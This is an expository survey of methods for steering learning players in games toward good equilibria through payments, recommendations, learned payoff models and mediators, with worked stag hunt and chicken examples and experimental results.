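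Without a steerer, a player can often gain by giving up no-regret learning against an opponent who still uses it. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) describes a 2019 proof by Deng, Schneider and Sivan that such a player can usually steer the opponent and earn, on average, almost as much as by committing in advance to the best possible fixed strategy.

Players can also resist steering together, and the large payments promised when the steerer sees only the path of play give them a reason to. In the rescaled stag hunt, if the steerer promises 10 to anyone who hunts Stag while the other plays Hare, hunters who take turns playing Hare each earn an average of about 5.4 per round, compared with just over 1 if they always hunt Stag together. Each would have earned slightly more per round by always hunting Stag while the other continued to alternate, so both have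 regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The theorem therefore excludes them, even though they earn more than the players it covers.

A steerer that adjusts its offers gives players another reason to stay away from the target. In the experiments, the bonus depended on how far the players were from it. Players using CFR+ don't try to influence future offers, but a patient player could deviate now and then to keep the bonus high.

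### Stopping too early

The guarantees are also weak for players who haven't had time to learn. With the two stag hunters and regret of √T, the limit on the average payment is larger than the game's entire payoff range until round 1,024. A game played once a week takes almost 20 years to reach that round. People may well learn faster than the regret limit guarantees, but a steerer would need evidence that these particular people do.

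Even after a long time, a good average doesn't show what the players are doing now. Players who reached the target in 95% of 10.24 million rounds could have spent the last half a million rounds hunting Hare, and they would probably continue if the steerer stopped paying then. Before ending payments, the steerer has to check that each hunter currently plays Stag well over 75% of the time.

In games with several moves, the players may also be following the target only in situations that arise during play, because the guarantee covers only how the game ends. If the target depends on a threat to punish deviations, the players may never have learned to carry it out. A single deviation after the payments end could then lead them to another equilibrium.

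## Steering when payoffs or learning rules are unknown

A steerer that keeps paying until each hunter plays Stag well over 75% of the time must know the 75% threshold, which comes from the payoffs. Many steerers don't know the payoffs. Others know the payoffs but not how the players learn, so they can't tell how much to pay or for how long.

Some steering requires very little knowledge of the payoffs. The payment rule for one-shot games, which gives a small bonus for the target action plus 1 if anybody else deviates, relies only on payoffs lying between 0 and 1. A steerer who is sure that joint stag hunting is an equilibrium can apply the rule without knowing the payoff for hunting hare. The payoffs matter when the steerer has to find out which outcomes are equilibria, or how much it would have to pay to hold players to an outcome that isn't one.

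### Why trying payments one by one fails

In the rescaled stag hunt, a hunter whose partner always hunts Hare gets 0.75 from Hare and 0 from Stag. The steerer sees what the hunter does but doesn't know these payoffs. It could raise the payment for Stag step by step and note the payment at which the hunter switches.

This would work if the hunter looked only at current payoffs, but a no-regret learner may compare total payoffs over all rounds. Suppose the steerer pays nothing for 1,000 rounds and then pays 1 per round for Stag, which makes Stag better by 0.25. A hunter who sticks to Hare for another 3,000 rounds still has no regret, because Hare has earned 3,000 over the 4,000 rounds and always hunting Stag would have earned the same. A steerer who gave up after 2,000 rounds would wrongly conclude that the gap between Hare and Stag is more than 1.

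### Learning payoffs by playing against the hunter

In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) solve this by making the steerer the hunter's opponent. The hunter chooses actions to maximize the sum of payoff and payment, and the steerer chooses payments to minimize it. Each payment must be between 0 and 2, and the payments must average 1 across actions, so the steerer can't pay nothing.

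The steerer does best by making all actions equally good, because the hunter would exploit any action that was better than the others. The payments then mirror the payoffs:

payment for a = 1 − (payoff of a − average payoff of all actions).

Here the average payoff is 0.375, so the steerer should pay 1.375 for Stag and 0.625 for Hare. It doesn't know this at the start, but it can get there by making whatever the hunter does less attractive. If the hunter has m actions and takes action a with probability x(a), the steerer sets

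new payment for a = old payment for a − η(x(a) − 1/m),

with adjustments to keep payments between 0 and 2. The step size η is √(m/T) for a run of T rounds. With two actions and 800 rounds, η is 0.05, and each payment moves by 0.025 when the hunter takes a definite action.

Suppose the hunter always takes the action that would have earned more in total so far, and starts with Hare.

| Round | Payment for Stag | Payment for Hare | Hare's lead in total earnings after the round |
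|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.375 | 0.625 | 6 |
| 31 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

In round 16 the two actions are equally good, but the hunter continues with Hare because Hare's total is still higher. The totals become equal only after round 31, when the payments differ by 1.5. A steerer that estimated the gap from the payments at the moment of switching would therefore get twice the true value. But the average payments over the 31 rounds are 1.375 and 0.625, which differ by exactly the true gap of 0.75. They must, because the totals can only be equal if the extra payments for Stag have made up for the extra payoff from Hare.

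After that, the payments swing back and forth. The steerer estimates each action's payoff, up to a constant, as the negative of that action's running average payment. It can't learn the constant, because adding the same amount to both payoffs wouldn't change what the hunter does.

The method works on any no-regret learner. If a player with m actions has regret of at most C√T after T rounds, the number of rounds needed for an error of at most ε grows like (m³ + C²m²)/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. With two actions and C = 1, the constants in the proof guarantee an error below 0.1 after about 37,000 rounds, though a typical learner probably needs far fewer. The paper also proves that any method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds, or 25 in this example, because a player who acts as if the payoffs were slightly different can still meet the no-regret standard.

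Learning the game this way costs the steerer about 1 per round on average, more than the hunter gets from the hare. Zhang and colleagues show that the total payment needed to learn a game grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so no scheme can avoid most of this cost in every game.

### Separating several players

With two hunters, the steerer also has to control what the partner does. To learn the first hunter's payoffs against a hare hunter, it sends the second hunter the signal "Hare" and pays 2 for complying, enough to outweigh any payoff in the game. It sends the first hunter a different signal, reserved for the player under study, and runs the method above. It repeats this for each hunter and each action of the other, which makes four phases. Ten players with two actions each require 5,120 phases.

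The signals keep what players learn in one phase from affecting how they play in the others. Zhang and colleagues assume that players have no regret for each signal separately, as if they kept a separate record for each. A program can do this by running one copy of its learning algorithm per signal. People are less likely to, since someone who has been paid for a month to hunt Hare won't forget it when the steerer announces a new phase. Whether a steerer can learn the payoffs of several players without signals is an open question.

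If players do treat every signal as a fresh start, the steerer can go back to trying payments one by one. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* develops this approach, using a new signal for each payment level. In the example above, the steerer knows only that Stag's shortfall is between 0 and 1. It tests payments of 0.25 and 0.75, each for 256 rounds if C = 1.

At 0.25, Stag is still worse by 0.5, so a hunter whose regret is at most √256 = 16 can choose it no more than 32 times. The steerer concludes that 0.25 is too little and, allowing for error, that the shortfall is at least 0.17. At 0.75 the actions tie, so the hunter may choose either and the test may be inconclusive, but the two levels are far enough apart that at least one always gives a clear answer. Each pair of tests cuts the range by at least a sixth, so 13 pairs narrow it from 1 to below 0.1.

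For a game with M outcomes, the number of rounds this method needs grows in proportion to M, while the bound Zhang and colleagues prove grows with M cubed. The newer method also works in games with several moves where the steerer sees only how each game ended. It takes much longer in these games if play rarely reaches some situations, because the bound on the number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the probability of reaching the rarest one.

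### The most a steerer can achieve

A steerer who has learned the payoffs must still choose a target. If the average payment must shrink to zero, as required so far, the steerer can target only equilibria of the original game. Zhang and colleagues drop this requirement and let the steerer maximise what it gains from the players' actions minus what it pays them.

They define a correlated equilibrium with payments as a rule for recommending actions together with a promised payment for every combination of recommendations and actions. If the others obey, no player can gain on average by disobeying, even with a plan such as "hunt Hare whenever the recommendation is Stag". The steerer's value is

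average of [steerer's gain − payments to all players] when everyone obeys.

Suppose a landowner wants one hunter to go after stags and the other after hares. With the original payoffs, maintaining this split costs 4 per round. If the split is worth 12 to the landowner, paying for it every round leaves 8, and no other arrangement does better. If it is worth only 5, paying leaves 1. The landowner then does better by paying nothing and recommending Stag to each hunter independently with probability 3/4. The hunters split up 37.5% of the time, which is worth 1.875 per round.

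A steerer that keeps paying can spend less by tying payments to recommendations as well as actions. Suppose two players each choose X or Y. The first wins 1 if the choices differ, the second wins 1 if they match, and the steerer wants above all to prevent both from choosing X. It can recommend the other three outcomes equally often and pay the second player 1 for choosing X when told to. This costs an average of 1/3 per round. If the payment depended only on the actions, the second player could also collect it by choosing X when told to choose Y, and the steerer would have to spend more.

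Zhang and colleagues prove that a steerer cannot guarantee a better long-run value than that of the best correlated equilibrium with payments. Against some no-regret learners, even a steerer who knows the payoffs exactly can do no better. A steerer who doesn't initially know the payoffs can approach the same value against any learners that meet the no-regret standard for each signal, with a shortfall that shrinks like T^(−1/4) over T rounds.

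The steerer first learns the payoffs, then computes the best arrangement and pays slightly more than it requires, to cover errors in the estimates. With the paper's choices for a stag hunt of one million rounds, the four learning phases take up 4% of the rounds, 10,000 each, and the steerer adds a bonus of about 0.03 to the allowance for errors.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* mixes the two stages instead. In a run of a million rounds, the steerer spends about 32,000 on learning, spread over the whole run, and steers in the rest using its current estimates. The paper settles a question about games with several moves by showing that a steerer who sees only the path of play can look for the best equilibrium while steering, if the players have no regret for each signal. Over T rounds, the distance from the target and the steerer's shortfall shrink roughly like T^(−1/4),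 and average payments like T^(−1/8).

The paper tests the method on a stag hunt with a threshold of 2/3. In 20 runs, the players started to follow recommendations after the first few updates. But the steerer's early recommendations were close to random, so the players first moved towards an even mix of Stag and Hare. They then moved towards Stag as the recommendations improved. Most of the delay came from the time the steerer took to learn.

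### Choosing between candidate learning rules

Huang and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the steerer knows the payoffs but has only a list of candidate learning rules for players who respond to current strategies and rewards. Before its single run with the real players, the steerer trains a strategy on simulations of every candidate. The strategy maximises

average over candidates of [β × score of the players' final behaviour − total payments],

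where β sets how much success matters compared with money. The payments may depend on everything that has happened so far, since past reactions are the only evidence about which rule the players follow.

The history quickly becomes too long to handle directly. If there are only a few candidates, the steerer can instead track the players' current strategies and the probability of each candidate. Suppose the players' learning rate varies randomly from step to step around an average of either 0.7 or 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A rate of 0.4 in one step is about 4.5 times as likely if the average is 0.7, so a steerer who initially considered both averages equally likely now assigns a probability of 82% to the lower one.

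Huang and colleagues ran this example on their stag hunt for 500 steps from 25 starting points, and counted a run as a success if the players ended within 0.01 of the best result.

| Strategy trained for | Success with slow learners | Cost | Success with fast learners | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Both, with updated probabilities | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

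A steerer who wrongly assumes that players learn fast usually fails, and one who wrongly assumes that they learn slowly overpays by almost half. The adaptive strategy reduces both problems, but it isn't clearly better than always assuming slow learners. If both kinds of learner are equally likely, the adaptive strategy costs 8.3 on average and fails 7% of the time, while assuming slow learners costs 9.4 and fails 0.5% of the time. A steerer who cares mainly about reaching the target might therefore prefer to assume slow learners.

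The theory guarantees a good result for every candidate if some strategy does very well on all of them and β is large enough. Huang and colleagues prove that steering is possible when players follow the replicator rule, which is the same as multiplicative weights in a one-shot game. The steerer needs enough steps and a high enough limit on payments, and the players must start with some probability on every action.

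In another experiment, the steerer didn't see the players' strategies. Two agents controlled by neural networks moved around a grid and could chase a stag or hares. Without steering, they settled on hares. A steerer that saw only their recent movements led them to the stag.

### When the list of candidates is long

Keeping a probability for each candidate learning rule becomes impractical when there are thousands of them. For such cases, Huang and colleagues split the run into a first phase that identifies the players' rule and a second phase that steers them as if the identification were correct.

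In their test, ten players each choose A or B and have no payoffs of their own. The steerer gains only if all ten choose A. Some players are greedy and learn more slowly when the steerer pays them more than a threshold amount, which prolongs the payments. Each player has one of two possible thresholds or none, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations.

Small payments don't help distinguish the types here, because every type behaves the same below the limits. A strategy trained to tell the types apart identified them almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300 of the 500 steps. The steering that followed achieved nearly the same result, at nearly the same cost, as steering with the types known from the start.

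These players are greedy according to a fixed rule. A player who knew that the first 30 steps were a test could pretend to be an ordinary learner during those steps, then slow down after the steerer had settled on the wrong type.

### Fitting the learning rule from a few observations

If the steerer can't list the candidate learning rules, it can try to estimate the players' rule directly. Canyakmaz and colleagues do this from about five observations. They assume the steerer knows the payoffs, sees the players' strategies, and can measure or estimate how fast those strategies are changing.

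The steerer first offers small random incentives and records how the players respond. It then fits a polynomial that predicts the speed of change from the current strategies and incentives. So few observations would fit many polynomials, so the steerer keeps only those that meet two conditions:

1. Each player's probabilities always stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
2. Players never move towards actions that are worse for them at that moment.

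The steerer uses the fitted rule to plan a series of incentives predicted to bring the players close to the target without large or abrupt payments. It applies only the first incentive, checks where the players are, and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

In the paper's stag hunt, a lone stag hunter gets 1 instead of 0, so the threshold is 2/3. The players follow the replicator rule, under which the probability x of Stag changes at the rate

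x(1 − x) × (payoff of Stag − payoff of Hare).

The players start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 of playing Stag. The first player expects 1.9 from Stag and 3 from Hare, so without a payment, this player's probability of playing Stag would fall at a rate of 0.26 per unit of time. A payment of 2 for Stag, the most the steerer may offer, makes it rise at a rate of 0.22 instead. After four observations and a short check of the fitted rule, the steerer brings both players to Stag by about time 8.

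Canyakmaz and colleagues repeated this from 100 starting points and compared their method with two other ways of fitting the rule.

| Way of fitting the rule | Final distance from Stag | Control cost |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial with both conditions | 0.0002 | 50 |
| Small neural network, with penalties for violating the conditions | 0.66 | 1,090 |
| Regression without the conditions | 0.78 | 1,270 |

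With so little data, most of the advantage seems to come from imposing the conditions strictly. But the test also suits the method, because the replicator rule is itself a polynomial. In a matching game with opposed interests, the players followed a non-polynomial rule, and the steerer aimed for an even mix of actions. Even with 50 observations, the players ended about 0.1 away from that mix on average.

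The control costs aren't amounts of money either, because the planner penalises the square of every incentive it offers, including those for outcomes that don't occur. It therefore penalises insuring lone stag hunters heavily, although the steerer would rarely have to pay out.

### Steering a crowd

With thousands of players, a steerer can't estimate each player's payoffs or strategy separately. Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, treat the population as a whole. They use a mean-field game (MFG), a model in which players are interchangeable and each cares only about the share of the others taking each action.

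The basic idea works even for a target that mixes actions. Suppose drivers have no preference between two roads, and the steerer wants 70% of them on road A. The payment for each road is

(target share − current share) + largest difference between the two.

If half the drivers use each road, the steerer pays each driver on A 0.4 and those on B nothing, at an average cost of 0.2 per driver. The payment for A falls to 0.1 when 65% of drivers use A and to zero at 70%. No driver has to randomise, because the steerer needs only the right share of drivers on each road.

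The problem is harder when a player's actions can lead to new situations with unknown probabilities, as when a taxi driver's choice of district affects where the next passenger wants to go. The steerer then doesn't know which shares are possible. In each round it sees the population's shares and the path of one random player. It keeps a set of models that fit these observations, picks the most favourable one, and pays the players to do what would be best if that model were true. If the result is worse than the model predicted, the new data rule that model out.

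The steerer changes its target only when its number of observations of some action in some situation has doubled. With 10 situations, 3 actions and 5 moves per round, the target changes at most about 3,000 times in a million rounds. This limit matters because players need time to respond to each new target.

For the same reason, Widmer and colleagues need a stronger assumption than ordinary no-regret learning, namely that players have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not only since the start. The hunter who stayed with Hare for 3,000 rounds because of past earnings would violate this assumption, with a regret of 750 over those rounds. Some simple algorithms satisfy it, with regret that grows roughly like √T. The average gap between the steerer's best possible and actual results then shrinks roughly like T^(−1/4). If the players have no payoffs of their own, average payments shrink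 at the same rate.

If the players do have their own payoffs, the steerer learns these too and tops up every action to the highest payoff the game could offer, so that the players' preferences no longer interfere. The guarantee covers only spending beyond these top-ups, which can themselves be expensive. Suppose the steerer believes that payoffs in the stag hunt go up to 5. Once everybody hunts Stag and gets 4, it still pays each hunter about 1 per round forever, although they would keep hunting Stag without payment. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of offsetting the players' payoffs may be cheaper.

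### A trained mediator for language-model agents

The learning rule of a language-model agent is hard to write down because the agent adapts by reading the history of the game in its prompt, and its behaviour depends on how the prompt describes the situation. In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues train a controller by trial and error, without modelling the learning rule. The controller decides when to intervene, and its only reward is the players' welfare. It has no access to the agents' internals and uses no scoring rules designed for a particular game.

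The mediator was tested in two versions, one that plans over several rounds and a simpler one that considers only the current round. The tests used standard two-player matrix games, including social dilemmas, and a market in which firms compete on price. In the matrix games, the planning version did significantly better than never intervening or always intervening. It matched the mid-ranked hand-written mediators, but the best hand-written mediator still beat it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in the short run by betraying the other.

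Both versions learned to intervene where the agents had trouble coordinating and to stay out where they managed by themselves, including in the price game. This restraint seems to matter, since removing the content of the planning controller's messages lowered welfare, while doing the same to a mediator that always intervened made no difference. But a steerer who cares about the firms' customers has to include them in the measure of welfare, or the controller may leave high prices alone.

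The main weakness is that a controller trained with one set of prompts did poorly with others. With the best-matched prompts, it outperformed the best hand-written mediator. A steerer who can't control the wording of the agents' prompts may lose most of that benefit.

Letting the agents talk to each other is a simpler alternative. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, let four agents in a stag hunt send one word each, which raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. Training agents on a sequence of increasingly complex games was less reliable and lowered their payoffs by 27.4% in a different game. A one-word message is therefore a useful baseline for testing any mediator built for such agents.

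### Which method to use

| Method | What the steerer must know | What it sees | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Range of payoffs, limit on regret for each signal | Every player's action | Close to the best correlated equilibrium with payments in the long run |
| *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* | The same, plus the order of moves and any chance probabilities | How each game ended | Close to the best equilibrium, with average payments that shrink to zero |
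| Huang and colleagues | Payoffs, a list that includes the true learning rule | Players' strategies | Close to the target at the end of a single run, if the list is short and steering is possible for every rule on it |
| Canyakmaz and colleagues | Payoffs, and that players move towards better actions | Players' strategies and how fast they change | A polynomial close to the true rule exists, but steering has only experimental support |
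| Widmer and colleagues | Range of payoffs, a family of payoff functions that includes the true one | Population shares and one player's path per round | Close to the best result on average, with payments close to an expensive baseline |
| Liu and colleagues | A measure of welfare | Results of play | None, only experimental support |

Using payments to learn players' payoffs suits programs that play many thousands of rounds, especially if the steerer can have them keep a separate record for each signal, but it is a poor choice for people who play once a week. For a small group whose payoffs are clear, such as firms deciding on a shared standard, the approach of Huang and colleagues is more realistic if past behaviour suggests a few plausible learning rules. If it doesn't, the steerer can fit a rule as Canyakmaz and colleagues do, provided it can measure players' strategies and not just single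 actions.

For traffic or other large crowds, Widmer and colleagues' payments are easy to compute from the share of the population choosing each action. The steerer should first check whether the target would sustain itself without payments. If it would, the steerer can stop paying once players reach it. A trained mediator makes sense for language-model agents whose prompts stay the same after training.

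Steerers who don't know the payoffs and know little about the players can still use the insurance promise if they are confident that the target is an equilibrium. They need only an upper limit on what a player could lose by being the only one to follow the target.

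## Recommending actions to the players

A steerer who can't credibly promise money, even as insurance, can still recommend actions to the players. A recommendation doesn't change anyone's payoffs, so it can work only by changing what players expect one another to do. That may be enough in a stag hunt, where hunters play Hare only because they doubt that the others will play Stag.

### Focal points

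Players sometimes coordinate without any message. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Any other place would have worked just as well if both had chosen it, but this one stood out. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point.

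In another of Schelling's questions, three people won a prize if they all put the letters A, B and C in the same order. Nine of the 12 people in the first role chose ABC, as did 10 of 12 in the second and 14 of 16 in the third. Three people drawn at random, one from each role, would match at least 55% of the time, compared with less than 3% if everyone picked an order at random.

When no equilibrium stands out, or the wrong one does, a steerer can make the target stand out by announcing it. An announcement that works for two stag hunters can fail for a larger group, because each hunter then needs more confidence that each of the others will follow it.

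### When obeying is an equilibrium

Robert Aumann (1974) showed that a steerer can do more than name an equilibrium. It can draw an outcome at random from a distribution that everyone knows, then tell each player only their own part. Let π(a, x_−i) be the probability that player i hears a while the others hear x_−i. Player i should obey a, if the others obey, when for every other action b

Σ over x_−i of π(a, x_−i) × [U_i(a, x_−i) − U_i(b, x_−i)] ≥ 0.

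The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if this holds for every player and every recommendation.

In the battle of the sexes, a public coin toss between the concert and the match satisfies this condition, because a player who disobeys alone gets 0 instead of 2 or 4. Each player averages 3. In the equilibrium where the players randomise independently, they meet only 44% of the time and average 1.33 each.

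Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) note in *Coordination via correlation* that the wording of a recommendation doesn't matter in theory. A light that turns red or green would work as well as the words "concert" and "match", provided both players interpret it the same way.

Private messages can achieve more than public ones in the game of chicken. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, and each can go or yield. The payoffs come from an experiment in Duffy and Feltovich (2010), *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*.

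| | Other yields | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| Go | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

A public coin toss that decides who goes gives each driver 6 on average. The steerer can instead pick one of three outcomes with equal probability: only the first driver goes, only the second goes, or both yield. It then tells each driver only what that driver should do.

A driver who hears "Go" knows that the other heard "Yield", so going gives a payoff of 9 and yielding gives 7. A driver who hears "Yield" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either message, so yielding gives an average payoff of 5 and going gives 4.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each gets an average payoff of 6.33.

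This works only if the messages stay private. A driver who knew that both had heard "Yield" would go, to get 9 instead of 7. The steerer can recommend that both yield up to 43% of the time, which raises the average payoff to 6.43. At that limit, though, a driver who hears "Yield" does no better by obeying than by going, so even slight doubt about what the other driver will do may change the decision.

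### Ignoring the message is an equilibrium too

A driver who thinks the other ignores the messages has no reason to heed them either. Every scheme of this kind therefore has equilibria in which everybody ignores the steerer. Game theorists call these babbling equilibria, and Duffy and Feltovich point out that chicken has one for each of its three Nash equilibria.

Learning doesn't solve the problem, because two hunters who hear "Stag" every round but always hunt Hare still have no regret. An announcement changes where such learners end up only if it changes what they do.

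Payments can rule out the babbling equilibria. In the bridge example, the steerer can promise slightly more than 4 to a driver who obeys when the other doesn't. Suppose a driver hears "Yield" but expects the other to yield whatever the message. Without the promise, obeying pays 7 and going pays 9. But half the time the other driver heard "Go" and is disobeying by yielding, so the promise adds just over 2 on average to the payoff from obeying, which makes obeying better. If a driver hears "Go" and the other goes too, the promise more than covers the 3 that yielding would have paid.

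Obeying is now a dominant strategy for each driver, and if both obey, the steerer pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz use this method to extend their zero-cost result to every correlated equilibrium. The steerer has to see what each player did and remember what it told them, but it no longer needs the players to trust one another.

### Targets that require chance

Advice also lets a steerer reach targets that it can't reach with payments alone. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game in which two players each choose A or B. They get 1 each if they match and lose 1 each if they don't. Suppose a third person, who has no choice to make, loses 10 whenever the two match. The three payoffs then total −8 for a match and −2 for a mismatch. In the best equilibrium, both players choose at random, and the total averages −5.

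Now suppose the steerer can only promise payments. In every round, the players look at the game with the current promises and play one of its equilibria, choosing one without randomising if there is one. They never have any regret, and there are three possibilities:

- They match. This can cost the steerer nothing, but the third person loses 10.
- They play a mismatch that is an equilibrium. Each could gain 2 by switching alone, so the steerer must pay each of them at least 2.
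- No outcome is an equilibrium without randomising. Some player, say the first, then wants to leave the outcome where both choose A, which requires a promise of more than 2 for the mismatch that follows. The second player must want to leave that mismatch for the outcome where both choose B, and the first must want to leave that one too. The steerer has therefore promised the first player more than 2 in both mismatches.

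The steerer therefore pays at least 2 for every mismatch. In the target equilibrium, the players mismatch half the time, so the average payment is at least 1 per round.

The steerer can solve this by randomising for the players. It tosses a separate coin for each player and privately recommends "A" or "B" based on the result. A player learns nothing about the other's recommendation from their own, so neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys. Following the recommendations is therefore an equilibrium in which the players themselves don't randomise, and the steerer can target it with the payment rules for no-regret learners.

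In this game, the steerer can promise 4 to a player who obeys when the other disobeys, plus a small bonus for obeying. Suppose the second player always chooses A. When the first player hears "B", obeying yields −1 and disobeying yields 1 before the steerer's payments. In half of these cases the second player also heard "B" and disobeyed, so the promise adds 2 on average to the payoff from obeying. This makes the two payoffs equal, and the bonus makes obeying strictly better. Once both players follow the advice, the steerer pays only the bonus, which it can reduce towards zero.

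(The promise that Monderer and Tennenholtz give for such devices is 2M + 1, where no payoff is larger than M in absolute value. Here that is 3, which adds only 1.5 on average and leaves disobeying the better choice. A promise of 4M + 1 is always enough, because other players' disobedience can raise the gain from disobeying by at most 4M.)

The same idea covers games with several moves, where the steerer advises each player as they reach a decision. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the steerer stops giving advice once two players have disobeyed, because it would otherwise need advice for too many possible histories. The number of ways the game can end can still grow to as much as the cube of the original number, so a game with 10 endings could become one with 1,000. Their general guarantee would then need 100 million times as many rounds, although they describe the count as very loose.

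### Campaigns that only some people follow

A public authority usually has to assume that many people will ignore its advice. Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2009), in *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, give the example of road signs that recommend a route to a bridge. Some drivers follow the signs, while others choose whatever is fastest given what those drivers do. Their model has four steps:

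1. The authority recommends an action to everyone.
2. Each player independently follows the recommendation with probability α.
3. The other players adjust until none of them can gain by changing alone.
4. The campaign wears off, and everybody moves towards their best reply until play settles.

The share of players who must comply depends heavily on the game. It can be very small when people split the cost of what they use. Suppose 1,000 commuters can each drive at a cost of 1 or share a bus line that costs 20 in total. If everyone drives, nobody wants to be the only passenger and pay 20. If a campaign persuades 5% to take the bus, those 50 people pay 0.40 each and the rest soon join them. When the campaign ends, nobody has a reason to go back to driving.

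If the campaign persuades only 1%, the ten passengers pay 2 each, nobody joins them, and the ten return to their cars. In general, for n players and any α above zero, the expected final cost is at most on the order of (log n)/α times the lowest possible cost. Without a campaign, it can be n times the lowest. The bound holds because if a share α of the people meant to use a route do use it, anyone else can join them for about 1/α times what they would pay if everyone complied. With α at 1%, however, the bound in the bus example is higher than the cost of everybody driving.

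When players want to match their neighbours in a network, the campaign needs more than half of them to follow its advice. In *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy*, Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2013) compare a poor equilibrium in such a game to two countries that use different systems of measurement and don't want to switch. If 40% of the people in one country try the other's system, the rest still deal mostly with people who use the old one, so they keep it, and the 40% eventually return to it.

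When more than half of the players comply, the campaign works if everyone has enough neighbours. For 1,000 players, the proof requires each to have at least 691 neighbours if 60% comply, or 111 if 75% do. If players have few neighbours, some will by chance be surrounded by players who don't comply. For example, if the population consists of separate groups of three and 60% comply, about 6% of the groups contain no complier.

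This problem disappears in a variant where every player repeatedly chooses between trying the advice and taking their best reply. If each player tries the advice more than half the time, the whole network reaches agreement, however few neighbours they have.

In other games, a campaign can fail even when it reaches almost everyone. Suppose each of several jobs runs quickly on its own machine and slowly on all the others, and two owners are using each other's machines. Neither gains by moving alone, because the machine they want is occupied. Balcan and colleagues show that these two owners can remain stuck even if the campaign reaches everyone else. If the authority judges the outcome by the slowest job, the campaign has then made no improvement.

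| Game | Share who must comply |
|---|---|
| Splitting costs | Any share above zero, with a weaker guarantee for smaller shares |
| Matching many neighbours | More than half |
| Running jobs on machines | No share below 100% is always enough |

A small fixed share is also enough in the games that *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games* (2011) studies, which include deciding when sensors in a low-power network should be awake.

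In a large stag hunt where everyone starts at Hare, the share of players who must follow the campaign's recommendation is the threshold at which Stag becomes the better choice. A subsidy for Stag lowers that threshold and so makes the campaign's task easier. But unless the subsidy makes Stag dominant, it would not move the population without the campaign.

The model's weak point is that it fixes α in advance. Zhang and colleagues object that it assumes some players will obey even when this is against their interest. In the stag hunt, the first players to comply give up a payoff of 3 and get almost nothing until others join. Compliance is therefore likely to be lowest where the campaign most depends on it.

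### Whether people obey

Early experiments by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992) and by Brandts and MacLeod (1995) used recommendations to select among a game's Nash equilibria, as the public coin toss does. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, used private messages to try to bring about a better outcome in a version of chicken. Players followed the messages roughly 80% of the time but were reluctant to follow some of them.

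The payoffs help explain why. Each player got 39 if both yielded and 3 if both went. If only one went, that player got 48 and the other got 9. The messages told both to yield 25% of the time and told just one to go the rest of the time. A player who was told to yield and was certain the other would obey could expect 21 from either action. If that player thought the other would obey only 80% of the time, the expected payoff was 22.2 from yielding and 22.8 from going, so doubt about the other player was a good reason to disobey.

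Cason and Sharma replaced each player's partner with a computer program that always followed its recommendations. People then followed the recommendations too, even when another person received the program's earnings. This indicates that they had disobeyed with human partners because they were unsure whether their partners would follow theirs, not because they cared how much their partners earned.

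Duffy and Feltovich then compared recommendations of different quality in the bridge game. They recruited 192 people, mostly students, who played 40 rounds with changing partners and received recommendations in 20 of them. The experimenters announced how they drew the recommendations, said that following them was optional, and gave the actions neutral names. They tested each type of recommendation on four groups of 12.

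| Recommendations | Average payoff if all obey | "Go" obeyed | "Yield" obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: one goes or both yield, one third each | 6.33 | 73.5% | 73.2% |
| Coin toss: one goes, the other yields | 6 | 56.7% | 77.7% |
| Bad: both go 20% of the time, otherwise one | 4.8 | 47.7% | 63.1% |
| Too good: both yield 80% of the time, otherwise one goes | 6.8 | 51.1% | 60.8% |
| Players who ignore the messages | 5.4 | 40% | 60% |

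The last row shows how often players' choices would match the recommendations by chance if they used the equilibrium in which both randomise. The first three types of recommendation are correlated equilibria. The fourth isn't, because a driver who hears "Yield" does better by going if the other driver obeys. Players learned to ignore the fourth type, and in the last five rounds they obeyed "Go" only 23% of the time, although few people heard that message. They would have followed these recommendations if they had only wanted to please the experimenters or raise everyone's earnings.

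The bad recommendations failed for a different reason. Going is the better action only if the other driver yields more than 60% of the time. With the good recommendations, when a driver heard "Go", the other driver yielded 73% of the time, so obeying was the better choice. With the bad ones, the observed compliance rates imply that the other driver yielded just under 60% of the time. Obeying "Go" would have been the better choice if everyone had followed the recommendations, but too few people followed them.

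Even the good recommendations hardly raised earnings. People averaged 5.44 with them and 5.39 without any, but would have averaged 6.33 by always obeying. Partial compliance changed what people did but gave them little of the benefit. The coin toss did a little better than the good recommendations, at 5.65, but none of the differences between types was statistically significant.

People therefore follow a recommendation when it is in their interest to obey if others do, and when the result is better than what they would get without advice. If either condition fails, compliance falls to little more than chance. A steerer who promises money can move players to an equilibrium that is terrible for them without paying anything, but a steerer who only recommends that equilibrium will probably fail.

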